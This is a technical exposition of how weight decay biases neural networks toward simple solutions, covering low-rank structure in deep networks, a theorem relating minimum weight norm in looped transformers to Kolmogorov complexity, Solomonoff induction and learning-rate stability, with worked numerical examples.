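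A ReLU neuron has degree 2, so for ReLUs ordinary decay is the penalty that does not depend on how work is divided among neurons. Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with ordinary decay. It used the frequencies about equally often, but in a typical neuron the main frequency accounted for only about 90% of the strength. The theorem does not cover this network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that enough ReLU neurons with single frequencies and random phases can solve the task, but not that decay selects such a solution.

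The theorem assumes that the training data include all p² pairs, so there are no unseen inputs. It identifies the features inside the network but doesn't show how the network would generalise from part of the table. The grokking experiments on modular addition are more direct evidence about generalisation.

Later work finds the same waves in other architectures, but often with fewer frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network used only a small set of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses solutions with about ln p frequencies, and finds that the average margin of trained networks rises with the number of frequencies they learn. These networks have more layers of weights than a plain ReLU network with one hidden layer, so ordinary weight decay's push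 towards fewer neurons may explain part of the difference.

Other explanations focus on the path of training instead of its end point. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a squaring network learned addition modulo 20 from inputs that encoded each number with three waves of different strengths. It learned the strongest wave first, then the others one after another. The paper lists margin maximisation as one of several proposed reasons for Fourier features and describes a precise theory of how they emerge as an open problem.

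## What kind of simplicity does weight decay favour in deep networks?

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, the representation cost depends mainly on how much the function's slope changes. Nobody has found an explicit formula for deeper ReLU networks, but there is one for deep linear networks, where adding layers makes weight decay favour low rank. Part of this result carries over to deep ReLU networks, where a function has low rank if it depends on its inputs only through a few intermediate numbers.

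### Deep linear networks

The predictions of a linear network with L layers depend only on the product A of its weight matrices. If A has singular values s₁, s₂, … and the layers are wide enough, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces A is

L Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L).

Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, trace this result to the literature on matrix factorisation. The exponent can be derived from a chain of single weights. If L weights multiply to s, the average of their squares is at least s^(2/L), with equality when they all have the same size. A network of matrices reaches the minimum by splitting each singular value into L equal factors, one per layer.

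With two layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a matrix is twice its nuclear norm, the same norm as in the matrix completion example. The table compares a rank-one matrix with a rank-two matrix at several depths.

| Layers | Cost with one singular value, 4 | Cost with two singular values, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 23.0 |

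Weight decay favours the rank-two matrix in a single-layer network, neither matrix in a two-layer network, and the rank-one matrix in deeper networks. As L grows, s^(2/L) tends to 1 for every non-zero singular value s, so the penalty divided by L tends to the rank.

Depth can therefore change a prediction. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, z), where z is missing. With two layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4, at z = 0.5, where the matrix has singular values 1.5 and 0.5. The only rank-one completion, z = 2, requires a sum of at least 5. With four layers, the minimum sum is 7.7 for z = 0.5 and 6.3 for z = 2, which is the lowest for any completion.

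For large L, the cost is approximately L times the rank plus twice the logarithm of the product of the non-zero singular values. When two matrices have the same rank, the second term determines which has the lower cost. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, interprets this term as a measure of regularity.

### Where depth makes no difference

If a linear network has only one output, A is a single row, and its only singular value is its length. Raising that length to a different power does not change which row is shortest, so weight decay selects the same linear function at every depth.

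*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves a similar result for regression without weight decay. For a fully connected linear network with one output, the solution found by gradient flow approaches the minimum-norm linear solution as the initial weights shrink to zero.

The effect of depth also depends on the architecture. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of L weights, so the smallest sum of squared weights that produces coefficients c₁, c₂, … is L Σⱼ |cⱼ|^(2/L). Depth therefore favours functions that use few inputs, even when the network has a single output.

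Networks that mix linear and ReLU layers behave similarly. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (Ongie and Willett, 2022) studies the effect of adding linear layers to a network with one ReLU layer. With one input, the extra layers don't change the minimum-norm interpolating functions. With several inputs, the penalty on the matrix of input weights involves its singular values raised to the power 2/(L − 1). According to *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023), this favours functions that depend on the inputs only through one or a few linear combinations.

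### Deep ReLU networks and norms

No kernel norm matches the representation cost of a network with one hidden layer. Ongie and Parhi prove that no norm matches the representation cost of deeper ReLU networks with several inputs and outputs.

A network with four layers of weights can compute either (max(0, x₁), 0) or (0, max(0, x₂)) with a chain of four weights equal to 1, so the sum of squared weights is 4. The average of these two functions needs two chains that each multiply to ½, which raises the smallest possible sum to 5.66. This sum is therefore not a norm, because under a norm the average of two functions of equal size is never larger than either of them. With two layers, the smallest sum is 2 for each function and for their average, so the violation appears only with more than two layers.

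Ongie and Parhi show that multiplying a function by c multiplies the smallest penalty needed to represent it by |c|^(2/L), as in a linear network. The smallest penalty for a sum of two functions is also at most the sum of their smallest penalties, because two networks can run side by side. Both results assume the penalty excludes the biases.

### Two notions of rank for nonlinear functions

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) gives two definitions that extend rank to piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces, the functions that ReLU networks compute.

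The Jacobian rank of a function is the largest rank, over all inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it counts the independent directions in which the output can vary locally. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two steps, one that maps the input to k numbers and one that maps those numbers to the output. Both steps must be piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

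Jacot proves that on any bounded set of inputs,

Jacobian rank ≤ lim R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank,

where R(f) is the smallest sum of squared weights, now including the biases, and the limit is for large L.

The upper bound comes from constructing a network in which a fixed number of layers reduces the input to k numbers, another fixed number computes the output from them, and the remaining layers only copy the k numbers. Each copying layer needs k weights of size 1, and these layers dominate the cost as L grows. The lower bound uses the linear formula, because the cost of a function is at least L Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L), where the sᵢ are the singular values of its Jacobian at any input.

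The two ranks agree for any function that is a linear map with invertible changes of coordinates before and after it. They differ for a function that maps each point on a circle to itself. The circle is one-dimensional near each point, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But any continuous map from a circle to a line sends some different points to the same place, so the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

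Symmetry is one source of low rank. If rotating the input around a fixed axis never changes the output, the output depends only on the position along the axis and the distance from it. The bottleneck rank is then at most 2, even if the input has hundreds of dimensions.

### Why the lowest rank is not always best

A linear model usually cannot fit the data if its matrix has too low a rank, but a nonlinear function of rank one can fit any finite data set with distinct inputs. It can project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then follow a curve through all the outputs. Jacot proves that at the global minimum of the penalised loss, a deep enough network computes an approximately rank-one function, even if the true function has a higher rank.

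The winding curve requires steep slopes, which add to the cost. Suppose the true function maps each point in a unit square to itself. It has rank 2 and costs exactly 2L. The shortest path through N random points in the square has length about 0.71√N for large N, and no two points in the square are further apart than √2. A rank-one function that fits N such points therefore has a slope of at least 0.5√N somewhere, and its cost is at least L(N/4)^(1/L).

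This is more than 2L if L is below log₂(N/4). So the true function is guaranteed to have smaller weights than any rank-one fit for up to 11 layers with 10,000 examples, and up to 17 layers with a million. The actual crossover may come at a greater depth, because this calculation uses only a lower bound on the size of the rank-one fit's weights.

In his experiments, Jacot never saw gradient descent fit the data with too low a rank, even in very deep networks. He attributes this to training ending at one of many local minima. Solutions of too high a rank were common, although they seemed to be rarer in deeper networks. Too high a rank does less harm than too low a rank, because a function of higher rank can approximate the true one closely without a winding curve.

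### The bottleneck structure

These results suggest that a deep network with small weights should put its extra layers where the representation is narrowest, because copying k numbers through an extra layer adds k to the weight penalty. The first few layers should reduce the input to k numbers, the layers in between should copy those numbers almost unchanged, and the last few should compute the output.

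Jacot's 2023 paper proves a version of this for the weight matrices. Suppose the squared norm of the weights is at most kL + c, and the Jacobian has rank k at some input. Then each weight matrix is close to a matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and all others zero. The squared differences, added up over all layers, come to at most

c − 2 ln(product of the non-zero singular values of the Jacobian).

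This bound doesn't grow with depth. If the bound is 5 and the network has 100 layers, at least 90 of them have a squared difference of 0.5 or less. The theorem applies to any weights with a small enough norm, even if training hasn't found the best ones.

A second theorem shows that the hidden activations are also nearly k-dimensional in most layers, provided that the NTK grows no faster than linearly with depth L. Jacot justifies this condition by appealing to large learning rates, which gradient flow does not use. He also gives an example in which the activations of minimum-norm networks grow without limit as depth increases. There is therefore no general proof that gradient flow produces nearly k-dimensional activations.

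In one experiment, Jacot trained a network with 13 layers of width 100 on 500 examples. The true function had 50 inputs, 50 outputs and rank 4. In the middle layers, the activations had a rank of approximately 4, and the ReLUs barely changed them.

Another experiment varied the depth at λ = 0.001 on a task with a true rank of 2. Deeper networks ended with lower-rank matrices in their middle layers, until training failed above 25 layers and all the weights went to zero. Within each range of depths that gave the same rank, the squared norm grew almost linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank, as the theory predicts.

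Jacot also trained a 25-layer network to predict how the loss of a small optimisation problem would change over time. The problem had many dimensions but was nearly unchanged by rotations around one axis. The network's middle weight matrices had two dominant singular values. Inputs that differed only by such a rotation had almost the same hidden representation, so the network had learned the symmetry without being given it explicitly.

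In classification, low rank limits how many classes can meet at a point. A rank-one classifier maps all inputs to a line, where each boundary point borders at most two classes. With four classes in the plane, two-layer networks produced points where three classes met, while nine-layer networks did not. Weight decay had little effect on this, probably because the usual classification losses favour small normalised weights even without it.

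For convolutional networks, *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) proposes a similar structure in which the middle layers keep only a few frequencies, mostly low ones. Its formula for the parameter norm that very deep networks need to represent a function is still partly a conjecture.

### Low rank in trained networks

If one weight matrix in a fully connected network has rank k, everything after it depends on only k numbers. The rank of each trained weight matrix is therefore an upper bound on the function's bottleneck rank.

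Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, prove that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay limits these ranks. For a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a gradient of rank one. After many steps, decay has nearly erased the older contributions, so the matrix is close to a sum of recent ones. With B examples per batch, learning rate η and decay λ, the matrix is within a relative error ε of one with rank at most

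B ln(2/ε)/(ηλ).

The proof makes no assumption about the data and covers many architectures, but it requires the ratio of the matrix's norms at successive steps to tend to 1.

The bound is often too large to be informative. In one test, with batches of 6 images, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.016, it allowed a rank of about 11,200 for an error of 10%, but the layers were only 10,000 units wide. The bound also grows without limit as η goes to zero, so it doesn't limit the rank under gradient flow. When gradient flow with decay comes to rest, the same reasoning shows only that the rank of a fully connected layer is at most the number of training examples.

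The experiments support the predicted trends better than they support the size of the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. They estimated each matrix's rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all lowered the average rank. The effect on test accuracy was marginal, so lower rank did not improve generalisation much here.

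Evidence from regression also suggests that weight decay favours low-rank weights. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compares fully connected networks trained on the SGEMM data set with weight decay λ = 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and zero. Only the networks with the strongest decay had weights that aligned with the directions in which the features varied. The paper links this alignment to low-rank weights.

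### Stationary points and model merging

*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) studies points where training stops because the decay and the loss gradient cancel. In a deep linear network with one output, every example's gradient for a given layer has the same left-hand factor, because the later layers treat all examples alike. The gradients therefore sum to a matrix of rank at most one, and since the decay cancels this sum, each weight matrix also has rank at most one.

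In a ReLU network, different examples activate different neurons, so this argument fails. For such networks, the paper bounds the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to the square root of the sum of all its squared singular values. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 1/√k for a matrix with k equal singular values. With logistic loss, its average over the L layers is at least

√(λ / F^(1/2 − 1/L)),

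where F is the training loss without the penalty. For ten layers, λ = 0.001 and F = 0.01, the bound is 0.08, which matrices with about 160 equal singular values would satisfy. It also becomes weaker as λ goes to zero, the limit in which the drift towards small norms is best understood.

In experiments, the average ratio rose with λ even in shallow networks that misclassified many examples. Low rank is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the structure of its task, because weight decay can produce low rank in a network that fits the data badly.

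The paper also uses these ideas to explain model merging, in which adding the weights of two networks trained on different tasks gives one network that performs both. Suppose two linear models f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ both start at (0.5, 0.5). One learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and the other learns to output 1 for (0, 1). Without decay, they end at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the summed model outputs 1.5 for both inputs. With very weak decay and enough training time, they end close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the summed model outputs close to 1 for both.

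Decay helps because it removes the part of the starting weights that each task does not use. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove that the error from merging is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as exp(−λt) and a term proportional to the overlap between the two tasks' inputs. Their proofs cover linear models, ReLU networks with one hidden layer and deep linear networks. For deep ReLU networks, their proof requires exactly orthogonal inputs and training that has converged. Their tests on fully connected ReLU networks partly agree with the theory, but many real tasks have inputs that overlap much more.

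### Does gradient flow find the right rank?

Most theoretical results linking weight decay to low rank apply to what *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calls idealised settings. Jacot's cost formulas describe the best possible weights, and the results of Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori hold at any stationary point, including poor ones. Even for diagonal linear classifiers, Yun and colleagues prove only that gradient flow without decay reaches a stationary point of the corresponding margin problem.

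Depth makes this gap wider, because it creates separate local minima for different ranks. An example is again a 2 × 2 matrix with a missing entry z, now with rows (0.1, 1) and (1, z), and a linear network with ten layers. The rank-one completion, z = 10, requires the smallest squared weight norm, 15.9. But a rank-two completion near z = 1.1 is also a local minimum, with a required squared norm of 19.9, and every path between the two passes through completions that require at least 20.2. The drift under very weak decay only lowers the norm, so if it begins near the rank-two minimum with a squared norm below 20.2, it can never reach the rank-one solution. Noise from stochastic gradient descent can make jumps between such minima possible.

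Training can also end at too low a rank. Take a linear chain of four equal weights w, trained on x = 1, y = 1 with λ = 0.01. The flow is

dw/dt = w³(1 − w⁴) − 0.01w.

The output rises to 0.99 if w starts at 0.2, but falls to zero if w starts at 0.05, because the decay is then stronger than the loss gradient. In a chain of two weights, any positive starting value leads to an output of 0.99. With more than two layers, a singular value that becomes very small cannot grow back, even if fitting the data requires it.

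Low rank can cause underfitting even at the global minimum. Suppose a linear network has uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, and the true map has a singular value of 0.4. At λ = 0.01, a single layer learns a value of 0.396 and two layers learn 0.39. With 25 layers, the best penalised solution drops this component, because keeping it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the training loss. At this depth, the solution drops singular values below about √(λL) = 0.5, where L is the number of layers. A deep network with too much decay can therefore lose weak but real patterns that a shallow one would only shrink slightly.

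## Is the function with the smallest weights the one with the shortest program?

In networks with one hidden layer, weight decay favours functions whose slope changes little, and in very deep networks it favours functions of low rank, so the kind of simplicity depends on the architecture. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is a far more general measure. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in one kind of network, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function depends almost entirely on this length. The proof covers only the weights with the smallest norm, and only in the limit of very long programs.

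### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these strings has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

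Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. No algorithm can compute K for every string, because it would have to determine which of the candidate programs ever finish.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff defined a prior that favors functions with short programs. If we feed the machine random bits, a given program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), so a function with a 10-bit program has a probability of at least 1/1,024. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian inference with this prior. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, adapts its main guarantee to predicting labels from inputs. The total expected loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of the true process by at most the length of the shortest program for that process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the excess over a million predictions averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction,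 even if later inputs are unlike earlier ones.

Learning requires some preference among functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, whose outputs are also between 0 and 18. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and the same number of them give each possible value at 0. For example, f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, both fit, but the first predicts 0 at x = 0 and the second predicts 9.

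Most programming languages express the first function more briefly, but we could design a language with a built-in command for the second. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure a program's length relative to everything the learner already has, which they call an "information vantage point". They prove that another predictor can outperform the resulting method only to the extent that the predictor contains extra information about the data.

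### What Musat proves

Musat studies looped transformers. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly. After each pass, Musat's network adds one blank position to its working context. It can output a symbol at any pass, and it stops when a designated neuron becomes positive. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies between −M and M.

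For any function f from strings to strings that a program can compute on every input, the theorem is

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂K(f).

Here ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of |θᵢ|ᵖ over all weights, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. The minimum is over all networks that compute f, whatever their size. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. For a million-bit program, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

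### From weights to a program

One half of the proof shows that a network with small weights has a short description. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always outputs zero, so we can delete it. The remaining weights fit into matrices with at most about N rows and N columns.

To describe such a matrix, state how many non-zero entries each row has, then give the column and value of each entry. A column number takes log₂N bits, and everything else takes a number of bits proportional to N. A fixed program that simulates any looped transformer can run the network from this list, so

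K(f) ≤ N log₂N + O(N).

With 1,000 non-zero weights, the column numbers take about 10,000 bits. Every non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, so the number of non-zero weights, N, is at most ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ.

The same description also bounds the test error. If a network fits n independent examples perfectly, then with high probability its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most about its description length divided by n. For 1,000 non-zero weights of size δ, the bound falls below 1% only with at least a million examples. The bound doesn't depend on how many zero weights the network has.

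### From a program to weights

The other half has to store K bits in about K/log₂K non-zero weights. The value of each weight holds only a few bits, so most of the information has to be in the positions of the non-zero weights. For example, if three entries of a 4 × 4 matrix equal δ and the rest are zero, the three can be placed in 560 ways, enough to store 9 bits. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 1,000 entries equal to δ can store about 11,400 bits.

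The network reads the matrix back one entry per loop. One group of neurons marks the current column and another marks the current row. Each row has a ReLU whose input is the sum of three numbers: the row's entry in the current column, δ if the row is the current one, and −δ. The ReLU outputs the entry if its row is the current one and zero otherwise.

The network writes the encoded program into its context, which then acts as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. A fixed set of weights, the same for every program, simulates a machine that decodes the program and runs it on the input. The reading circuit grows with the width of the matrix, but more slowly than the number of stored weights, so its share of the norm vanishes in the limit.

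### Why the network needs loops and fixed precision

Loops let a network reuse its weights, as a program reuses its instructions. A short program can check whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s by reading one symbol at a time and flipping a bit at each 1. A network without loops runs for a fixed number of steps, so it generally needs more weights for longer computations, even if the program stays short.

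Without fixed precision, a single weight between 0 and 1 could store a million-bit program in its binary digits, and its square would still be less than 1. Fixed precision prevents this and also makes all the norms behave alike. Each non-zero weight adds between δᵖ and Mᵖ to ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, so ‖θ‖ₚᵖ equals the number of non-zero weights up to a constant factor. In Musat's construction, nearly all the non-zero weights have size δ in the limit, so ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ is almost exactly their number, whatever p is.

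With continuous weights, the squared norm is a poor measure of program length. Multiplying the output of a two-layer ReLU network by 1/1,000 divides the smallest possible sum of squared weights by 1,000 but hardly changes the length of the program. Gradient flow also needs continuous weights, because its infinitesimal steps cannot move a weight from one multiple of δ to the next. The theorem therefore applies to a different kind of network from those in which the drift towards small norms is best understood.

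### How long the programs have to be

Even a million-bit program is far from the limit. With the matrix size that Musat chooses, storing it takes about 375,000 non-zero weights, whereas the formula gives 50,000. A better size reduces the total, including the reading circuit, to roughly 160,000.

The gap is much larger for squared weights at fine precision. Most weights in the reading circuit have size 1, so at δ = 1/256 each adds 65,536 times as much to the sum of squares as a stored weight. A matrix that holds a million bits needs at least 1,000 columns, and its reading circuit then adds about 9,000 to the sum, while the formula predicts a total of 0.77. A more efficient circuit might add less, but the proof barely constrains the smallest norm for programs of this length.

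The theorem also can't rank functions whose program lengths are close. Suppose two functions fit the data, and their shortest programs are 10,000 and 10,100 bits long. The theorem is about ratios in a limit, so it doesn't resolve this 1% difference, and the function with the longer program may have the smaller weights. Under Solomonoff's prior, the 100-bit difference makes the shorter program about 10³⁰ times as likely.

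Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) obtain a stronger kind of guarantee by replacing weight decay with training objectives that directly measure the model's description length. They prove that there are such objectives for transformers whose minimum compresses any dataset to within an additive constant of the optimum, as the limits on the model's resources increase.

### How strong the decay should be

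The smallest norm grows like K/log₂K, while Solomonoff's prior penalises K itself. Musat makes up for the missing logarithm by adjusting the decay strength. Let the loss be −log₂P(data | f), the number of bits needed to encode the training labels when f is known. Let C be the smallest possible sum of this loss and K(f). If the penalised loss is

−log₂P(data | f) + λ‖θ‖ₚᵖ with λ close to δ^(−p) log₂C,

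each weight of size δ costs about log₂C bits, roughly the length of its address. The function at the global minimum then has a total description length whose ratio to C tends to 1.

The function that attains C is the MAP estimate under Solomonoff's prior. The function with the smallest weights can still make different predictions, because the theorem compares only the two functions' description lengths. This weight decay also grows with the complexity of the task, while the theorems about drift along the zero-loss set hold in the limit where the decay goes to zero.

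### Random weights do not give Solomonoff's prior

The result about the smallest norm doesn't extend easily to a prior over weights. Suppose we draw every weight of a looped transformer independently from one distribution, which may depend on the network's size, and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm tends to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output, because a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never connect into a working path.

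Musat calls these findings partial. Networks with an unlimited number of non-zero weights might still give a sensible prior over programs, even though their norms are large.

A prior that falls exponentially with the norm also fails, because its total over all functions is infinite. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, but the smallest norm grows only like K/log₂K, so the probability of each function falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions.

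Zero weights explain much of the difference between norm and probability. Requiring a weight to be zero adds nothing to the norm, but it lowers the probability of drawing the network at random. If the values −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probability of drawing a million zeros is 3^(−1,000,000), which corresponds to about 1.6 million bits. A program that needs only a few hundred non-zero weights can therefore be extremely improbable in a large network, unless most of the other weights can vary without affecting the output.

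Mingard finds that Solomonoff's prior asymptotically follows Zipf's law, like the priors he measured for ordinary random networks. This similarity doesn't show that the priors assign high probability to the same functions, since two priors can both follow Zipf's law and rank functions in opposite orders.

### Circuits and formulas

For networks without loops, the natural counterpart of a program is a circuit. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates binary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates to ResNets, whose layers add their output to their input. A circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, so Jacot counts the gates needed for an error of at most ε.

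The theorem concerns functions that need on the order of ε^(−γ) gates to approximate to within ε, with γ above 2. Jacot calls these functions "Harder than Monte Carlo" because estimating an average to within ε by random sampling takes a number of samples proportional to ε^(−2). Averaging many such functions increases the number of gates by at most a constant factor. The set of functions with a given circuit size is therefore almost convex, which is unusual for a set defined this way and might make small circuits easier to find.

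On the network side, Jacot multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its effect on the output and adds up the results:

R = Σᵢ |θᵢ| ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖.

If R is small, we can delete most connections at random and rescale the others. Roughly R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. A circuit can then simulate the remaining network. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R, which also depends on how strongly each layer can amplify changes.

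In the other direction, Jacot builds ResNets from circuits. Converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising the complexity measure might give a circuit of about a million gates when 1,000 would be enough. The bounds also depend on how smooth the function is, so a function with a small circuit but a sharp jump can still have a high complexity measure.

Musat describes this result as an equivalence between circuit size and weight norm, but R is not the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises. In a chain of L weights with product s and an input of size 1, R is L|s| whatever the individual weights are, while the smallest possible sum of squares is L|s|^(2/L). These are equal for two layers, but for ten weights with a product of 4, R is 40 and the smallest sum of squares is 13.2. Jacot moved away from the sum of squares because in deep networks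 it leads to a notion of rank, which isn't convex. Proving that gradient descent finds a nearly minimal circuit remains a goal for later work.

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies the small two-layer network with first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1, where the norm matches formula length exactly. The match involves no logarithm because formula length counts the conditions on single inputs, not the bits needed to name those inputs.

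Parity, which tests whether an odd number of inputs are 1, shows how far apart program length, circuit size and formula length can be.

| Measure | Network in the theorem | Parity of 7 inputs | Parity of 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Looped transformer | One short program | The same program |
| Circuit size | ResNet | At most 24 gates | At most 76 gates |
| Formula length | Two layers, weights −1, 0 or 1 | 448 conditions | About 10.5 million conditions |

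The circuits combine the inputs one at a time, using four gates for each. A two-layer formula has to list every combination of inputs with an odd number of 1s. Whether small weights favour parity therefore depends heavily on what the network can reuse.

### Does deep learning approximate Solomonoff induction?

Some researchers think deep learning works because it approximates Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it, but call their evidence preliminary. Bushnaq studies the question using Bayesian learning with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space.

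For any weights that predict well, let 2^(−C) be the share of weight space whose log-probabilities match theirs to within ε on every possible input. Over N predictions, the Bayesian learner's expected loss is then at most C + Nε bits higher than those weights' loss. This bound resembles Solomonoff's, with C in place of program length. Neither bound requires new inputs to resemble the training inputs, whereas standard singular learning theory assumes they do.

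Small weights would correspond closely to short programs if every function with a short program also took up a large share of weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, such as families of polynomials. It might hold for networks that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, but proving it for transformers that write out intermediate steps turned out to be harder than expected.

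Musat's theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it bounds a norm rather than a share of weight space. His negative result for independent random weights is some evidence against a simple correspondence, but it leaves the most relevant case open. Even a proof of such a correspondence would apply only to Bayesian learning, and gradient flow with weight decay does not in general sample from the posterior.

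A broader version of the idea treats deep learning as program synthesis, meaning a search for simple algorithms made of reusable parts. Its supporters point to trained networks that solve modular addition with sine and cosine waves, and to some image classifiers that detect cars by combining separate detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. These examples show that training can find structured algorithms, but they are weak evidence that it tends to find the shortest one.

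*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* reports more direct support from networks whose weights take only two values. Any measurement of algorithmic simplicity has to use a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. If the two values are −1 and 1, the weights of all networks of the same size have the same norm, so the norm can't explain the trend toward simplicity.

The theorems partly support the program-synthesis view. In a looped network with fixed precision, the smallest weights correspond to a nearly shortest program when programs are long enough. But no training algorithm can always find those weights, because their norm would then give a computable estimate of K for every string, which is impossible. Limiting the number of loops removes this obstacle, but the search can still be extremely hard. According to Jacot, even for circuits, no known algorithm is much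 better than trying all the possibilities.

Critics of counting arguments for AI risk raise a different objection. In these arguments, people estimate how likely training is to produce a dangerous system by comparing how many possible systems are dangerous and how many are safe, sometimes weighting the systems by program length. The critics reply that Solomonoff's prior is irrelevant because training adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, and does not search over programs of varying length.

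A fixed size alone doesn't rule out a preference for short programs. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long, but one function is determined by the first 100 bits, whatever the rest are. Then 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs compute it, so a program chosen uniformly at random computes it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bushnaq's version of Solomonoff induction uses a uniform prior of this kind. Similarly, the number of non-zero weights can vary within a network of fixed size.

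The objection is stronger for running time. A network that runs for a fixed number of steps can't run a short program that takes much longer, so circuit size is the better comparison for it. Looped transformers and language models that write out intermediate steps can run for longer on harder inputs.

Local search is a more serious problem for the analogy than fixed size. Solomonoff induction compares all programs, however different they are, while gradient flow can only move from one setting of the weights to nearby ones. In Musat's construction, moving one non-zero entry can turn the stored program into an unrelated one, so a nearly correct pattern gives little information about the correct one. Training is more likely to find an algorithm whose parts are useful on their own. One network learned modular addition this way, adding one wave at a time, and each new wave reduced the loss further.

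## What changes when the learning rate is finite?

Real training uses a finite learning rate η, but full-batch gradient descent has the same stationary points at every learning rate. Each step changes the weights θ by −η∇F_λ(θ), where F_λ = F + (λ/2)‖θ‖² is the loss with the decay penalty, so the weights stop moving exactly where ∇F_λ is zero. However, the learning rate affects which of these points are stable and which one training reaches.

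### Stability and sharpness

Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. Along a direction in which its second derivative is S, one step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, as in linear regression.

Whether a minimum is stable depends on its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature in the most curved direction. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that, in the quadratic approximation, gradient descent with learning rate η stays near a minimum exactly when the sharpness is at most 2/η. Gradient flow has no such limit. Weight decay of strength λ adds λ to every eigenvalue, so weak decay hardly changes the condition.

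For the model f(x) = uvx and the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Its sharpness on the zero-loss set is u² + v², which is also the squared norm of the weights, so large steps rule out exactly the solutions with large norms. At a learning rate of η = 0.5, only solutions with a squared norm below 4 are stable. The smallest possible squared norm is 2, so no solution is stable if η is above 1.

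Finite steps also change the path. If the current error is r = uv − 1, one step of gradient descent with decay multiplies u² − v² by

(1 − ηλ)² − η²r².

Without decay, the flow keeps u² − v² constant, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²r². So as long as η|r| is below 1, errors of either sign bring the two weights closer in size. The table shows where training without decay ends if it starts at (2, 0).

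| Learning rate | Limit on the squared norm, 2/η | Squared norm at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | none | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.61 |
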